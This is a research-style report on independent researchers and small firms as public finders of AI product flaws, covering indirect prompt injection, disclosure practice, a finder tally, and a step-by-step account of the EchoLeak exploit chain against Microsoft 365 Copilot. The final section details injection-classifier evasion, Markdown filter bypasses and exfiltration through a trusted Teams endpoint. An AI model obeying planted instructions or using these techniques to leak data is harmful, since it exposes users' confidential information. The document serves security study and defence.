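# Independent researchers and small security firms as finders of flaws in AI products

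## From a flaw in an AI product to a public report

An AI product, such as ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot or the coding agent Claude Code, is a language model together with the software, accounts, data and tools through which customers use it. Its vendor is the company that makes or operates it. Much of what the public knows about security flaws in these products comes from people who do not work for the vendor. Some are independent researchers, who publish findings in their own name, whether or not they have another security job. Others work at universities or for security companies of every size. A small security firm is one that had fewer than 250 employees when it published the finding.

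Whether individuals and small firms were the main public source of findings about flaws in AI products from 2023 to 2025 depends partly on what counts as a flaw and on how findings are made public. Many flaws probably never become public.

### The model and the software around it

A language model only receives and returns text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions, such as opening a mailbox, running a command or sending a message, and decides which actions are allowed. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports on tests that Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee Security, ran against coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to the article, the harness contains the approval logic, tool permissions, file path restrictions and output handling, which makes it the security boundary when nobody checks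 each step by hand.

Besides the harness, an AI product involves the data the customer has connected (mail, documents, source code), the tools, the user's account and the display. The product often uses the account's permissions. The display is easy to overlook, but a chat window that loads pictures from the web sends a request for each one, and the address in that request can carry other information too.

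A model can therefore behave well in conversation while the product around it leaks secrets. In a pattern that Meged described, a bot extracts commands from a stranger's bug report. The harness approves the commands because they look safe, then posts their output on a public thread by default. Approving the commands and posting the output are each defensible, but together they publish secrets. This is an exploit chain, which uses several weaknesses in sequence to cause a harm that none of them causes alone.

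### Instructions and data in one stream

The stranger's bug report is a case of indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in content that an AI product reads, such as an email or a web page. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the idea in February 2023 in *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed that an attacker with no access to the product could plant text where the product would later retrieve it, whereas earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They demonstrated this against Bing's chat and code-completion tools. They also foresaw assistants that would read a hostile email, look up personal data and send it on.

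Jailbreaking, in which a user persuades the model to write something the vendor forbids, is a different problem from prompt injection. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for someone else. Willison, a programmer and blogger, coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an old website flaw in which text typed into a form runs as a database command.

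Web developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models offer no place to apply such a fix. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far, and nothing in that operation separates data from instructions. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that an unprivileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a model inherently confusable and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection.

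Vendors use the harness to tag each piece of a model's input as coming from the operator, the user or a tool, and they train models to give these sources different authority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated why prompt injection works. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of four models, using identical passages wrapped in different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. Then they wrapped text written by real users in the tag for tool output. If the tag determined how the models represented the text, the classifiers should have identified almost none of it as user text. Instead, they put the probability of "user" at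 76 to 88% on average, which shows that how the text sounded outweighed its tag.

The same measurement predicted whether attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, the success rate rose from 2% where the planted command registered least as user text to 70% where it registered most. The four models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that larger ones behave the same way. But in another experiment by Ye and colleagues, a plain hidden command worked at most 2% of the time on every model but one. They attribute this to models having memorised familiar attacks, which would explain why a new phrasing so often works.

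### One hostile email

Suppose an office worker has an AI assistant that can read her mail and search her company's documents. A stranger sends her a message that looks like a supplier's enquiry. It includes instructions for the assistant to find a confidential document and add a picture to its answer, with words from the document in the picture's web address.

The next morning, she asks for a summary of her unread mail. The harness fetches the messages and gives them to the model. The model follows the stranger's instructions along with hers, and the harness runs the document search because she is allowed to see the document. When the answer arrives, her chat window tries to load the picture, and that request sends the confidential words to the stranger's server. She hasn't clicked on anything, and the summary itself may be good.

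The leak needed three things at once: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker can write, and a way out. These are the conditions that Willison named the "lethal trifecta". The way out is also called an exfiltration channel. Without the document search and the mailbox there is nothing to steal. If the assistant read only text from trusted colleagues, the stranger could not address it. If the chat window refused to load outside pictures, and no other tool could make a request, the model would be just as deceived and the document would stay where it was. (Other harms need less. A planted instruction can distort the summary without any way out.)

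A single email connection can meet more than one of the conditions, since a mailbox holds private correspondence and accepts messages from anyone. Willison lists 14 cases of this kind of attack between April 2023 and February 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Slack and others. He writes that almost all the vendors fixed them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data left the product. This is a sensible repair because it is ordinary software that an engineer can test. But the model remains as easy to confuse as before, so data can leak again if the product has another route out.

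### What an endpoint scanner sends and grades

An endpoint scanner is a tool that sends test prompts to a model or chat interface and grades the replies. A well-documented one is garak, a free tool that Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, modelled on the scanners with which network engineers look for open services. Its "probes" are sets of prompts, each set aimed at one kind of failure, and a run can send thousands. Because a model's output varies, garak collects several replies to each prompt. "Detectors" then grade the replies, some by looking for keywords and some with a trained classifier. (The garak documentation also uses the word "harness", for the part that organises the test run. That is unrelated to the harness of an AI product.)

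The result is a failure rate. In the worked example in garak's *Reading the results*, a detector with a list of offensive words passes 17 of 20 replies, so the failure rate is 15%. According to garak's *FAQ*, the scores have no scientific validity, except that a higher pass rate is better, and scores from different probes cannot be compared. Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment*, the manual for a product built on garak, describes sending a model increasingly aggressive prompts and measuring whether it complies or refuses.

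A test that checks whether a model complied or refused examines only its reply, but the leak in the email example happened in a request from the worker's chat window to a stranger's server. To catch it, a tester needs a mailbox containing the hostile message, a document worth stealing, the real display, and a way to notice that the data left. The garak scanner can cover part of this. It includes probes for indirect injection and for covert requests to send a conversation to an outside server, and it can test a whole product because it accepts any program that returns text as a target. However, its detectors examine only the returned text. The keyword detectors are also limited, as Derczynski and colleagues concede, because each finds one known problem and does not generalise to new ones.

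### The path of a report

Suppose a researcher rather than a thief finds the flaw in the email assistant. Researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means they report the flaw privately and publish after a fix or an agreed period. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates such reports, describes phases of discovery, reporting, triage, remediation, public awareness and deployment of the fix. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) gives the common waiting period as 90 days. A finding can fail to reach the public at nearly every point in this process.

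After finding a flaw, the researcher has to show that it is real, for instance by planting a harmless secret in a test account and recovering it from outside that account. Some people stop there because they lose interest, or they may keep the technique for later use or sell it. In these cases, no public record will show that they had it.

Researchers who want to report a flaw privately may find that the vendor has no channel for it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, searched for reporting channels at 264 AI vendors and found none at 96 of them, or 36%. Some vendors run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports. Others publish only a disclosure policy, with rules on what outsiders may test and how to report flaws, or just an email address. Researchers who find no proper channel may write to customer support. Staff there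 may overlook or undervalue the report, according to joint guidance by US, Japanese, Dutch and British agencies that TechInformed describes in *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox*.

During triage, the vendor's staff try to reproduce the flaw and decide whether to accept the report. They may reject it as out of scope or as intended behaviour, in which case it becomes public only if the researcher publishes it. The decision depends largely on what the researcher has demonstrated. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability by its effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability, and advise against counting the mere bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique. Under that rule, extracting a confidential document would qualify, but slipping a message past an injection filter often would not.

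**Fix and bounty.** Most AI assistants run on the vendor's own servers, so the vendor can fix a flaw for every customer with one change, and nobody outside the company need notice. If there is a bounty, it may come with conditions. Programme terms typically require researchers to withhold publication until a fix is out, according to guidance from BSA, a software industry association. A blanket non-disclosure agreement can prevent publication altogether, and CISA and NSA advise vendors against imposing one, as CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* reports.

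A CVE is a public identifier for one vulnerability, which security teams and their tools use to track it. An advisory is the vendor's public notice of the flaw, the affected versions and the fix. Vendors largely control both. The CVE Program authorises organisations to assign CVEs, and many of these are vendors that assign them to flaws in their own products. According to HackerOne's *CVE Requests*, a vendor on that bounty platform requests the CVE, and the platform assigns it after the vendor has posted an advisory, so a vendor that posts nothing gets no CVE by that route. Flaws in hosted services are more likely to go without a CVE, because customers have nothing to install. SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities* reports that Google Cloud promised to assign CVEs to critical flaws even when customers don't need to act. Less severe flaws may still get no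 CVE.

The researcher may describe the flaw in a blog post or a talk, or do neither. A flaw can have a detailed write-up but no CVE, or a CVE with a two-line description that doesn't name the finder, so a count based on a single kind of document will miss cases.

Flaws found by outsiders are more likely to become public than flaws found by vendors. An outsider who wants credit has a reason to publish, while a vendor's engineer who finds the same flaw in a hosted product can fix it the same day without publishing a CVE, advisory or blog post. Public records therefore probably overstate outsiders' share of all flaws found, though nobody outside the vendors can say by how much.

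What counts as one flaw is unsettled. The CVE Program tells those who assign identifiers to ask whether weaknesses can be fixed independently, and to count conditions that depend on one another as one vulnerability. The email assistant's flaw could count as one leak or as two faults, one in how the product handles mail and one in how it loads pictures. EchoLeak, an email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, got past several separate defences, but Willison (2025) lists it under one CVE in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

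## Who found the major flaws of 2023 to 2025

Individuals and small firms published most of the well-known attacks on AI products from 2023 to 2025, if a public list kept by Simon Willison is a fair guide. By this report's count, they published 18 of the 23 disclosures on the list that fit the rule set out below. Johann Rehberger alone published eight of the 18.

### Choosing a list

Many CVE records credit whoever reported the flaw, so they could support a count by type of finder. Lbath and colleagues used those credits, along with lists that AI labs and vendors publish, to pick out the roughly 2,600 of 304,028 records dating back to 2018 that name an AI system as finder. They did not aim to sort the human finders by employer. A credit also doesn't show how many people a firm employed when it reported the flaw.

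A count made from memory will mostly include famous cases, so it is safer to start from a list that someone else compiled for another purpose.

One possible source for a count is MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a US non-profit organisation. But the catalogue is short. When Trend Micro, a large security company, announced its own case study, it put the number accepted since 2020 at 31. That case study is about cloud servers and containers that run AI, not about an assistant or agent. Companies also submit their own work, so a count from ATLAS would partly measure which companies choose to submit. Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS*, for example, describes how that firm contributed a case study, eight attack techniques and four sub-techniques.

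Willison's list is the "exfiltration-attacks" tag on his blog, which covers prompt injection attacks that steal private data. It held 45 posts by July 2026. Willison (2026) covers August 2024 onwards, and Willison (2024) goes back to April 2023. He was collecting examples of a kind of attack, and had no apparent reason to favour one type of finder. The list may omit attacks that do damage without stealing data.

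This section counts a Willison post if he published it between 2023 and 2025 and it reports a working attack on a named AI product, or on a named connector between a model and a customer's data. Each post counts as one disclosure, however many flaws it describes. Of the 41 posts from those years, 23 qualify. The rest are mainly essays, talks, product documentation, news of a fix for a flaw already on the list, and research that didn't target a specific product. The count excludes an article on image attacks against GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, because it is an essay, and a warning from Rehberger about link previews in chat apps, because it concerned Slack and Discord bots in general.

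The dates below are those of Willison's posts, which can be weeks or months later than the discovery.

| Date | Product | Finder | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2023 | ChatGPT | Roman Samoilenko | Individual |
| May 2023 | ChatGPT Plugins | Johann Rehberger | Individual |
| Nov 2023 | Google Bard | Not named in the post | Unknown |
| Dec 2023 | Writer.com | Kai Greshake and PromptArmor | Individual and small firm |
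| Jan 2024 | Amazon Q for Business | Not named in the post | Unknown |
| Apr 2024 | Google NotebookLM | Johann Rehberger | Individual |
| Jun 2024 | GitHub Copilot Chat | Johann Rehberger | Individual |
| Aug 2024 | Google AI Studio | Johann Rehberger | Individual |
| Aug 2024 | Microsoft Copilot | Michael Bargury | Individual (co-founder of Zenity) |
| Aug 2024 | Slack AI | PromptArmor | Small firm |
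| Oct 2024 | Mistral Le Chat | Researchers behind the Imprompter paper | University |
| Dec 2024 | xAI's Grok | Johann Rehberger | Individual |
| Dec 2024 | Claude app for iOS | Johann Rehberger | Individual |
| Feb 2025 | ChatGPT Operator | Johann Rehberger | Individual |
| May 2025 | GitLab Duo | Omer Mayraz, Legit Security | Small firm |
| May 2025 | GitHub's MCP server | Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, Invariant Labs | Small firm |
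| Jun 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Aim Labs | Small firm |
| Jun 2025 | Atlassian's MCP server | Cato Networks | Large security company |
| Aug 2025 | Cursor, connected to Jira | Zenity Labs | Small firm |
| Aug 2025 | Ten products, mostly coding agents | Johann Rehberger | Individual |
| Sep 2025 | Salesforce Agentforce | Sasi Levi, Noma Security | Small firm |
| Oct 2025 | Comet and Fellou browsers | Brave | Other technology company |
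| Nov 2025 | Google Antigravity | PromptArmor | Small firm |

(An MCP server is a connector that gives a model access to an outside service through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard.)

Individuals made ten of the disclosures and small firms made seven, and they share the one on Writer.com. A university team, a large security company and another technology company made one each. Two posts don't name the finder, and none credits the vendor's own staff. The first 14 rows are the cases Willison listed by product and month in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, so the rule for which cases to include is consistent with his summary.

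Individuals published nine of the first 14 disclosures, up to February 2025, while small firms published six of the nine that followed. These numbers are too small to show a steady trend, but lone researchers were more typical of 2023 and 2024 than of late 2025.

### Who counts as independent

In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) introduces Rehberger as an "Independent AI researcher". The post is about the first half of a series in which Rehberger published one report a day through August 2025. The first 15 reports covered ten products, including ChatGPT, Cursor, Claude Code, Devin and GitHub Copilot. Rehberger released them under his own name, and Willison does not mention an employer.

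He would still count as independent if he had a security job elsewhere, as long as his employer didn't make the products he tested. But such a loose definition obscures the fact that a salaried professional with years of training is a different kind of resource from a hobbyist.

Bargury is harder to classify. He presented his attacks on Microsoft Copilot under his own name at DEF CON, a hacker conference, and one of the demonstrations pointed to posts on his personal website. But he also co-founded Zenity, a firm that sells security for AI agents and has its own row in the table a year later. The table lists him as an individual, though a reader could fairly count him with the small firms without changing the combined total.

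Greshake was lead author on the February 2023 paper that introduced indirect prompt injection. Ten months later, he and PromptArmor reported the flaw in Writer.com.

Other people in the table worked on behalf of their firms. Willison names only Mayraz in his post on GitLab Duo, but the demonstration sent the stolen code to an address at legitsecurity.com, his employer's domain. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner worked for Invariant Labs. Calling these three independent would overstate the number of individual finders and hide the companies that paid for the work.

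Firm size is the weakest part of the classification. Willison gives no headcounts. Without payroll figures, the table is based on the presumption that six start-ups (PromptArmor, Legit Security, Invariant Labs, Aim, Zenity and Noma) each had fewer than 250 employees when they published. Cato Networks had well over 250. Listed security companies such as Tenable, Radware and Varonis do not count as small either, even when a team of two or three did the research.

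### What universities contributed

Universities have only one row in the table, which understates their contribution. Company researchers described the underlying weakness before most of these products existed, though later accounts disagree about who was first. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) credits Branch and colleagues at the company Preamble, who showed in 2022 that handwritten inputs could make GPT-3 and several older language models drop their original instructions, and who reported the problem to OpenAI. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) instead credits Perez and Ribeiro, of the company AE Studio, with the first systematic study. Greshake and colleagues, a largely academic team, took the step that matters most for the table by introducing indirect prompt injection. According to Willison, all 15 of Rehberger's August reports begin with a model reading untrusted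 content.

Academic studies also tend to test many products at once. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* reports that researchers tried an attack framework called HouYi on 36 real applications and found 31 susceptible, which is more applications than the table has rows. Most of those results never became separate headlines naming a product, so a list of disclosures will include few of them.

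Willison's list does include the Imprompter paper. It describes an algorithm that turns a readable malicious prompt into apparent gibberish with the same effect, and shows the attack working against Le Chat and other targets. Willison considered the disguise the new part, since the method of extracting the data was already familiar. For university researchers, a new method is the publishable result and the flaw in a particular product is evidence that the method works, while a security firm has more reason to emphasize the product.

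### Moving the doubtful cases

Willison's list also omits disclosures that belong in any history of the period. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) announced seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT that November, including ways to extract a user's private information. The security company Trail of Bits published at least two disclosures in 2025. *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) covered running commands on a victim's machine through an agent ("RCE" is remote code execution). Another covered hidden instructions that appear when an AI product shrinks an image.

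The next table shows how adding such cases or changing the doubtful labels affects the result. Each row applies its changes to the original 23.

| Change to the count | Individuals and small firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 23 | 78% |
| Leave out the two unnamed finders | 18 of 21 | 86% |
| Leave out Rehberger | 10 of 15 | 67% |
| Count each named finder once | 10 of 13 | 77% |
| Count the 15 August 2025 reports separately | 32 of 37 | 86% |
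| Add seven flaws from Tenable and two from Trail of Bits, all as large-company work | 18 of 32 | 56% |
| Treat all six start-ups as large, and Bargury's work as Zenity's | 10 of 23 | 43% |
| Treat Rehberger as working for a large company | 10 of 23 | 43% |
| Add the 31 applications from the HouYi study | 18 of 54 | 33% |

Individuals and small firms still account for a majority when Rehberger is excluded. Their share would fall below half only if at least five of the six start-ups had been over the 250-employee line. They also keep a narrow majority when the Tenable and Trail of Bits work is added. This is a harsh test, because Tenable's flaws are counted one by one while Rehberger's 15 reports remain a single entry, and Trail of Bits is assumed, without evidence, to have been large.

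Reclassifying Rehberger would remove the majority. Whether that is reasonable depends on the purpose of the count. If the count is meant to show who chose the target, did the testing and published the result, he belongs with the individuals, whoever employs him. If it is meant to show whether people without institutional backing can do this work, his employment would matter a good deal, as would that of everyone else in the individual rows.

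The HouYi line changes the answer the most, and it also changes the unit of counting from published attacks to vulnerable products. Showing that a test prompt works on an application is a weaker finding than showing that a stranger can read someone's mail, and the study could count an application as susceptible without evidence of a leak. Still, anyone who prefers to count vulnerable products would conclude that universities were the main source.

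Rehberger or PromptArmor contributed to 11 of the 23 disclosures. If the August reports count separately, Rehberger alone accounts for 22 of 37. The number of new public disclosures could fall quickly if either finder stopped.

### What the advisory studies counted

Two studies from 2026 examined hundreds of published vulnerability records related to language models, far more than Willison's list contains. Neither study sorted the records by who found the flaw, and most of the records concern a different kind of software.

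Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched GitHub's advisory database for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain" and found 295 advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026. They reviewed the 133 affected packages by hand. The main purpose of 84 packages was to run or coordinate a language model, and these packages accounted for 226 of the advisories. Another 33 packages had little or nothing to do with language models and turned up because of a keyword.

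Shifat and colleagues drew 100 advisories at random from the relevant packages and labelled them by type of risk, allowing more than one label each. Supply chain problems, meaning weaknesses in components that other software builds on, appeared in 44. Excessive agency, where a model has more permissions than it should, appeared in 20, and prompt injection in 18. They found no class of code weakness peculiar to language models. Most of the defects were of long-known types, such as running untrusted input as a command. They noted that GitHub's records have no field to show whether a model plays a part in the attack, so they had to read much of the material by hand.

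Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, applied a stricter test by checking whether the attack had to pass through a model. They began with 230 open-source components listed as targets on huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software, and found 2,888 distinct vulnerability records for them in three public databases. Five researchers reviewed the records and judged 2,772 unrelated to language models. Of the other 116 records, 75 described conventional flaws in software that uses a model, and only 41 described flaws that needed the model to act before the attack could work.

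In 20 of those 41 flaws, the software executed code or an expression that the model had written. In four, it displayed the model's output unsafely, the category closest to the image leaks that recur in Willison's list. Ma and colleagues rated 51.2% of the 41 as critical, a higher share than among conventional flaws. The size of the gap is unclear because they report it as 30.3 percentage points in the abstract and 35.1 in the body of the paper.

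Both studies cover open-source packages, which developers download and build into their own software. Vendors run ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Slack AI on their own servers, and flaws in these products rarely lead to a GitHub advisory. Shifat and colleagues acknowledge that their data exclude vendors' own advisories. Python and JavaScript packages supplied 258 of their 295 records, so sorting the records by finder would mostly show who audits open-source Python and JavaScript. The researchers who find flaws in vendor-run products may be a different group.

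Headline totals of "AI vulnerabilities" can be misleading. By Ma and colleagues' test, only about one record in 70 from these AI components described an attack that needed a language model.

### How the public record distorts the count

The first table includes none of the vendors' own staff, but it is a poor measure of how much they find. In a paper that Willison summarised in January 2025, Microsoft's security testers described examining 100 generative AI products and models and offered eight general lessons. If the team had published one flaw for each of 25 of them, those flaws would have outnumbered the table's entries. Google DeepMind's security team explained how it tests for indirect prompt injection, but used a hypothetical email assistant as its example. Willison tagged both pieces, but neither counts as a disclosure because neither reports a flaw in a product on sale.

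"Finder" in the table means the party that published the flaw, who may not have been the first to find it. In a July 2026 case, for example, Ayush Paul found a way to make Claude leak details about its user through the tool that fetches web pages. Anthropic fixed the flaw but paid no bounty, saying its staff had already identified it. Outsiders can't confirm that. If that is true, Paul was publicly credited with a flaw he was the second to find, and if he hadn't published, perhaps no one would have been credited.

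Outsiders also find the same flaws as one another. Rehberger's August series included a flaw in Anthropic's connector for local files that Elad Beber reported separately. In November 2025, PromptArmor, Rehberger and a researcher who goes by P1njc70r all reported flaws in Google's new coding tool, Antigravity, within about a week. The table credits PromptArmor because Willison's post is mainly about its attack. All three are individuals or small firms, so crediting a different one would not change the totals, but the credit for any single flaw can be fairly arbitrary.

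Publicity is another source of bias. EchoLeak, ForcedLeak (the Agentforce attack) and HackedGPT all had names suited to headlines. Aim Labs also coined a term, "LLM Scope violation", for the pattern behind EchoLeak, though Willison thought the pattern was already familiar and didn't need a new term. Firms that sell AI security have an obvious reason to present their findings this way. A flaw without a name or a press release is less likely to reach a blogger who collects examples, which probably favours firms over individuals, and all outsiders over a vendor's engineers. The evidence here doesn't show how large the effect is.

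Willison follows Rehberger closely enough to have a separate tag for him, so he may have recorded a larger share of Rehberger's work than of anyone else's. That would inflate the individuals' total, but the majority remains when Rehberger is left out of the count.

Using CVE records instead of the blog would distort the count more. Only two of the 23 posts mention a CVE number. One is about EchoLeak, which received a CVE even though Microsoft 365 Copilot is a hosted service. The other is the August round-up, where Willison gives numbers for two of the 15 reports, both about coding tools that run on a developer's own machine (Cursor and GitHub Copilot). He gives none for Devin, Google Jules and the other agents that run on a vendor's servers. Some flaws may have received identifiers that Willison didn't mention, but a count based on CVEs would still lean heavily towards installed software.

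These biases do not all skew the record in the same direction. Vendors' silence matters most, and it limits the claim to public disclosures. Individuals and small firms were the main source of public disclosures about attacks that steal data from AI products.

### Whether 2026 looks different

Willison tagged four more attacks between January and July 2026. He credits PromptArmor with one, on Anthropic's Claude Cowork, and Paul with another. He doesn't name a finder for the other two, on Superhuman's email assistant and Microsoft Copilot Cowork. Varonis, a larger company, also disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2026, according to trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*. These cases are too few to show a change in who finds the flaws.

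Signs of change are clearer in ordinary software, where people now find flaws with the help of AI models. One post that Willison (2026) files under "ai-security-research" is about rclone, an open-source file-copying tool. Its maintainer received about 20 security reports through GitHub in the project's first ten years, and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. In another post, a team at the security firm Calif describes using AI to find a flaw in the messaging app WeChat and write a first working exploit in about two days, then build a self-spreading attack in a further week. The team believed that work on this scale used to take a larger group months. If that also holds for AI products, the size of a security firm or research team will become a poorer guide to what it can find.

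## How the EchoLeak chain was built

EchoLeak, one of the small-firm disclosures counted above, was an exploit chain in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions about an office worker's mail, files and chats. It worked much like the hostile email described earlier, but it also had to get past all of Microsoft's defences, which the earlier example left out.

Aim Labs, the research arm of the start-up Aim Security, found the chain and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, five months before publishing it. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the team's own account and includes routes that only partly worked. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Fortune magazine that the team took about three months to reverse-engineer Copilot (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*).

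Microsoft found no evidence that an attacker had used EchoLeak against a customer, according to SiliconANGLE, and Aim Labs knew of no affected customer. The flaw's identifier is CVE-2025-32711. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates it critical, at 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, CVSS. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* shows a score of 7.5, based on an assessment that the flaw exposes data but doesn't let an attacker alter it or interrupt the service.

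### Getting an outside email into the model's input

Only a company's employees can ask Copilot questions, so an outsider can't ask it for a document. But he can email an employee. When she asks Copilot a question, it searches her mail, files, internal sites and Teams chats for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. Those passages can include text from the outsider's email, because the login requirement only restricts who can ask questions.

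It is unclear whether customers could have closed this route, because Aim's own pages contradict each other. According to Ravia, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack, to the best of the team's knowledge. Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, a page of questions and answers, says Copilot's default configuration was at fault and that customers could have set Copilot to ignore external emails or used data-protection labels.

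The attacker also needed Copilot to retrieve his email from the mailbox, but he didn't know what the employee would ask. Many retrieval systems convert each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. They then choose the passages whose embeddings are closest to that of the question. The embedding of an email about one subject would be close to those of few questions, so such a system would rarely retrieve it.

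Ravia's team considered spreading copies of the same instructions across the embedding space by changing random characters in each copy. They tried this on an OpenAI embedding model and found that the similarity between a text and its altered copy could fall to 0.7, where identical texts score 1. A phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science scored higher. But the team didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, or even whether its search worked this way, so they couldn't place the copies where they wanted.

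They settled for a simpler method, a single long email divided into sections on common workplace subjects, with the instructions repeated in each section. A question about any of those subjects could retrieve part of the email. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* mentions staff onboarding and leave of absence as examples. Ravia writes that this was enough to get the email retrieved for various topics, but gives no success rate.

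The attack was "zero-click" in the sense that the victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything, but she did have to use Copilot. Goldman's article describes Copilot scanning mail in the background, which suggests that an email could trigger the leak on arrival. In Ravia's account, nothing happens until the employee asks a question that makes Copilot retrieve the email.

### Passing the injection classifier

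Microsoft had trained a classifier to detect planted instructions, which the company calls cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA), before they reached the model. Aim Labs got past the classifier by writing the email as though its instructions were for the human recipient. The email never mentioned Copilot, AI or assistants.

This is a hard case for any classifier, since business emails are full of requests to the reader. A request to collect some figures and put them in a certain format is harmless when a colleague carries it out, but an attacker may use the same wording to target a model. Ravia thinks such emails are difficult but not impossible to detect, and blames a shortage of good training examples.

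More examples became available in the same month that Aim Labs published EchoLeak, when *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) presented a dataset from a public contest. According to Microsoft (2025), which ran the contest, more than 800 people took part and the dataset has over 370,000 prompts. A classifier trained on these prompts may miss fewer attacks, but Microsoft describes classifiers as a "probabilistic" defence, meaning that they lower the odds of an attack without ruling it out.

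The researchers needed to know that Copilot had a classifier to detect prompt injections and what kind of wording set it off. They also needed wording that the model would still act on, because an email that is too indirect may get past the classifier and then have no effect.

### Drawing on private data

The defence at this step of the chain was access control, which lets Copilot read only what its user can read. As in the earlier example, it didn't help, because the employee was entitled to see the documents. Ravia compares this to another confused deputy, a Unix program that runs with its owner's privileges no matter who starts it.

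The attacker didn't need to know which secrets existed, because the email had the model choose the most sensitive item in its input, which a capable model can do well. Anything in that input could leak, including the conversation so far, the passages Copilot had just retrieved, and details such as the names of the user and her organisation. The input didn't contain the whole mailbox, but the attack also worked in conversations of several turns, where more material accumulates in the input.

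Aim Labs uses the term "LLM scope violation" for this link, where untrusted text causes a model to use trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia argues for a new term by pointing to older software. "Buffer overflow" covers a broad class of memory errors, and he credits the narrower term "stack overflow" with helping engineers develop a specific protection against that kind. Willison was unpersuaded. The name matters less than whether anyone can build such a protection for AI products, which Aim said it had done.

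Microsoft offered finer controls that let customers label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them. Such a rule works whatever the model has read, but only for labelled files.

### Getting a link past the filter

The team still needed a way to get the data out. They first thought of having Copilot include a link in its answer, with the confidential words in the link's web address. If the employee clicked the link, her browser would send those words to the attacker's server.

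Microsoft had anticipated this, and Copilot filtered out links to outside websites before the user could click on them. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation for formatting, which usually puts a link's address right beside the link text. In a less common form, the link text has a label, and the address appears elsewhere in the answer under that label. Copilot's filter did not remove links written this way.

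To find this gap, the researchers had to know Markdown's lesser-used forms and check which of them were left intact in a real answer. Their attack now worked, but only if the user clicked.

### Making the browser fetch an image

Browsers load images automatically, so an image could replace the link and remove the need for a click. Copilot's filter also covered images, but it missed those with labelled addresses, just as it did with links. This step required knowing that Markdown's syntax for images and links is nearly the same, but it required no new insight about the model.

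The answer now contained an image address with confidential text in it, but the browser still didn't request the image. The Copilot page had a Content Security Policy, which lists the domains from which the browser may load each kind of content, and the attacker's server wasn't on the list.

### Leaving through a domain the page trusted

Ravia published the policy's list of image sources. Without duplicates, it has 29 entries, 11 of which are wildcards that admit every subdomain of a site. Nearly all belong to Microsoft services. The researchers could therefore make the victim's browser contact many Microsoft servers, but none outside the list, so they needed a listed server that would pass the data on.

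Ravia describes this as tedious work. The browser was loading an image, so it would not run any returned code, and he writes that it would not follow a redirect to another site either. The team began with SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, where an attacker can set up a site. SharePoint no longer allowed them to run their own code on such a site, which would have been the easy solution. Eventually they found a SharePoint function that fetches content from an outside address to embed it in a page. It sent the data out, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

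They then found a function in Microsoft Teams that did the same without an invitation, which completed the chain. The browser requested an image from Teams, which the policy allowed. Teams then fetched the address in the request, which belonged to the attacker and contained the confidential text.

Willison calls the Teams address an open redirect, a page that sends a visitor's browser to any site named in the request. In Ravia's account, a Microsoft server makes the outside request itself. The difference affects the repair, because a policy that also checks where redirects lead would stop a redirect but not a request that never passes through the browser.

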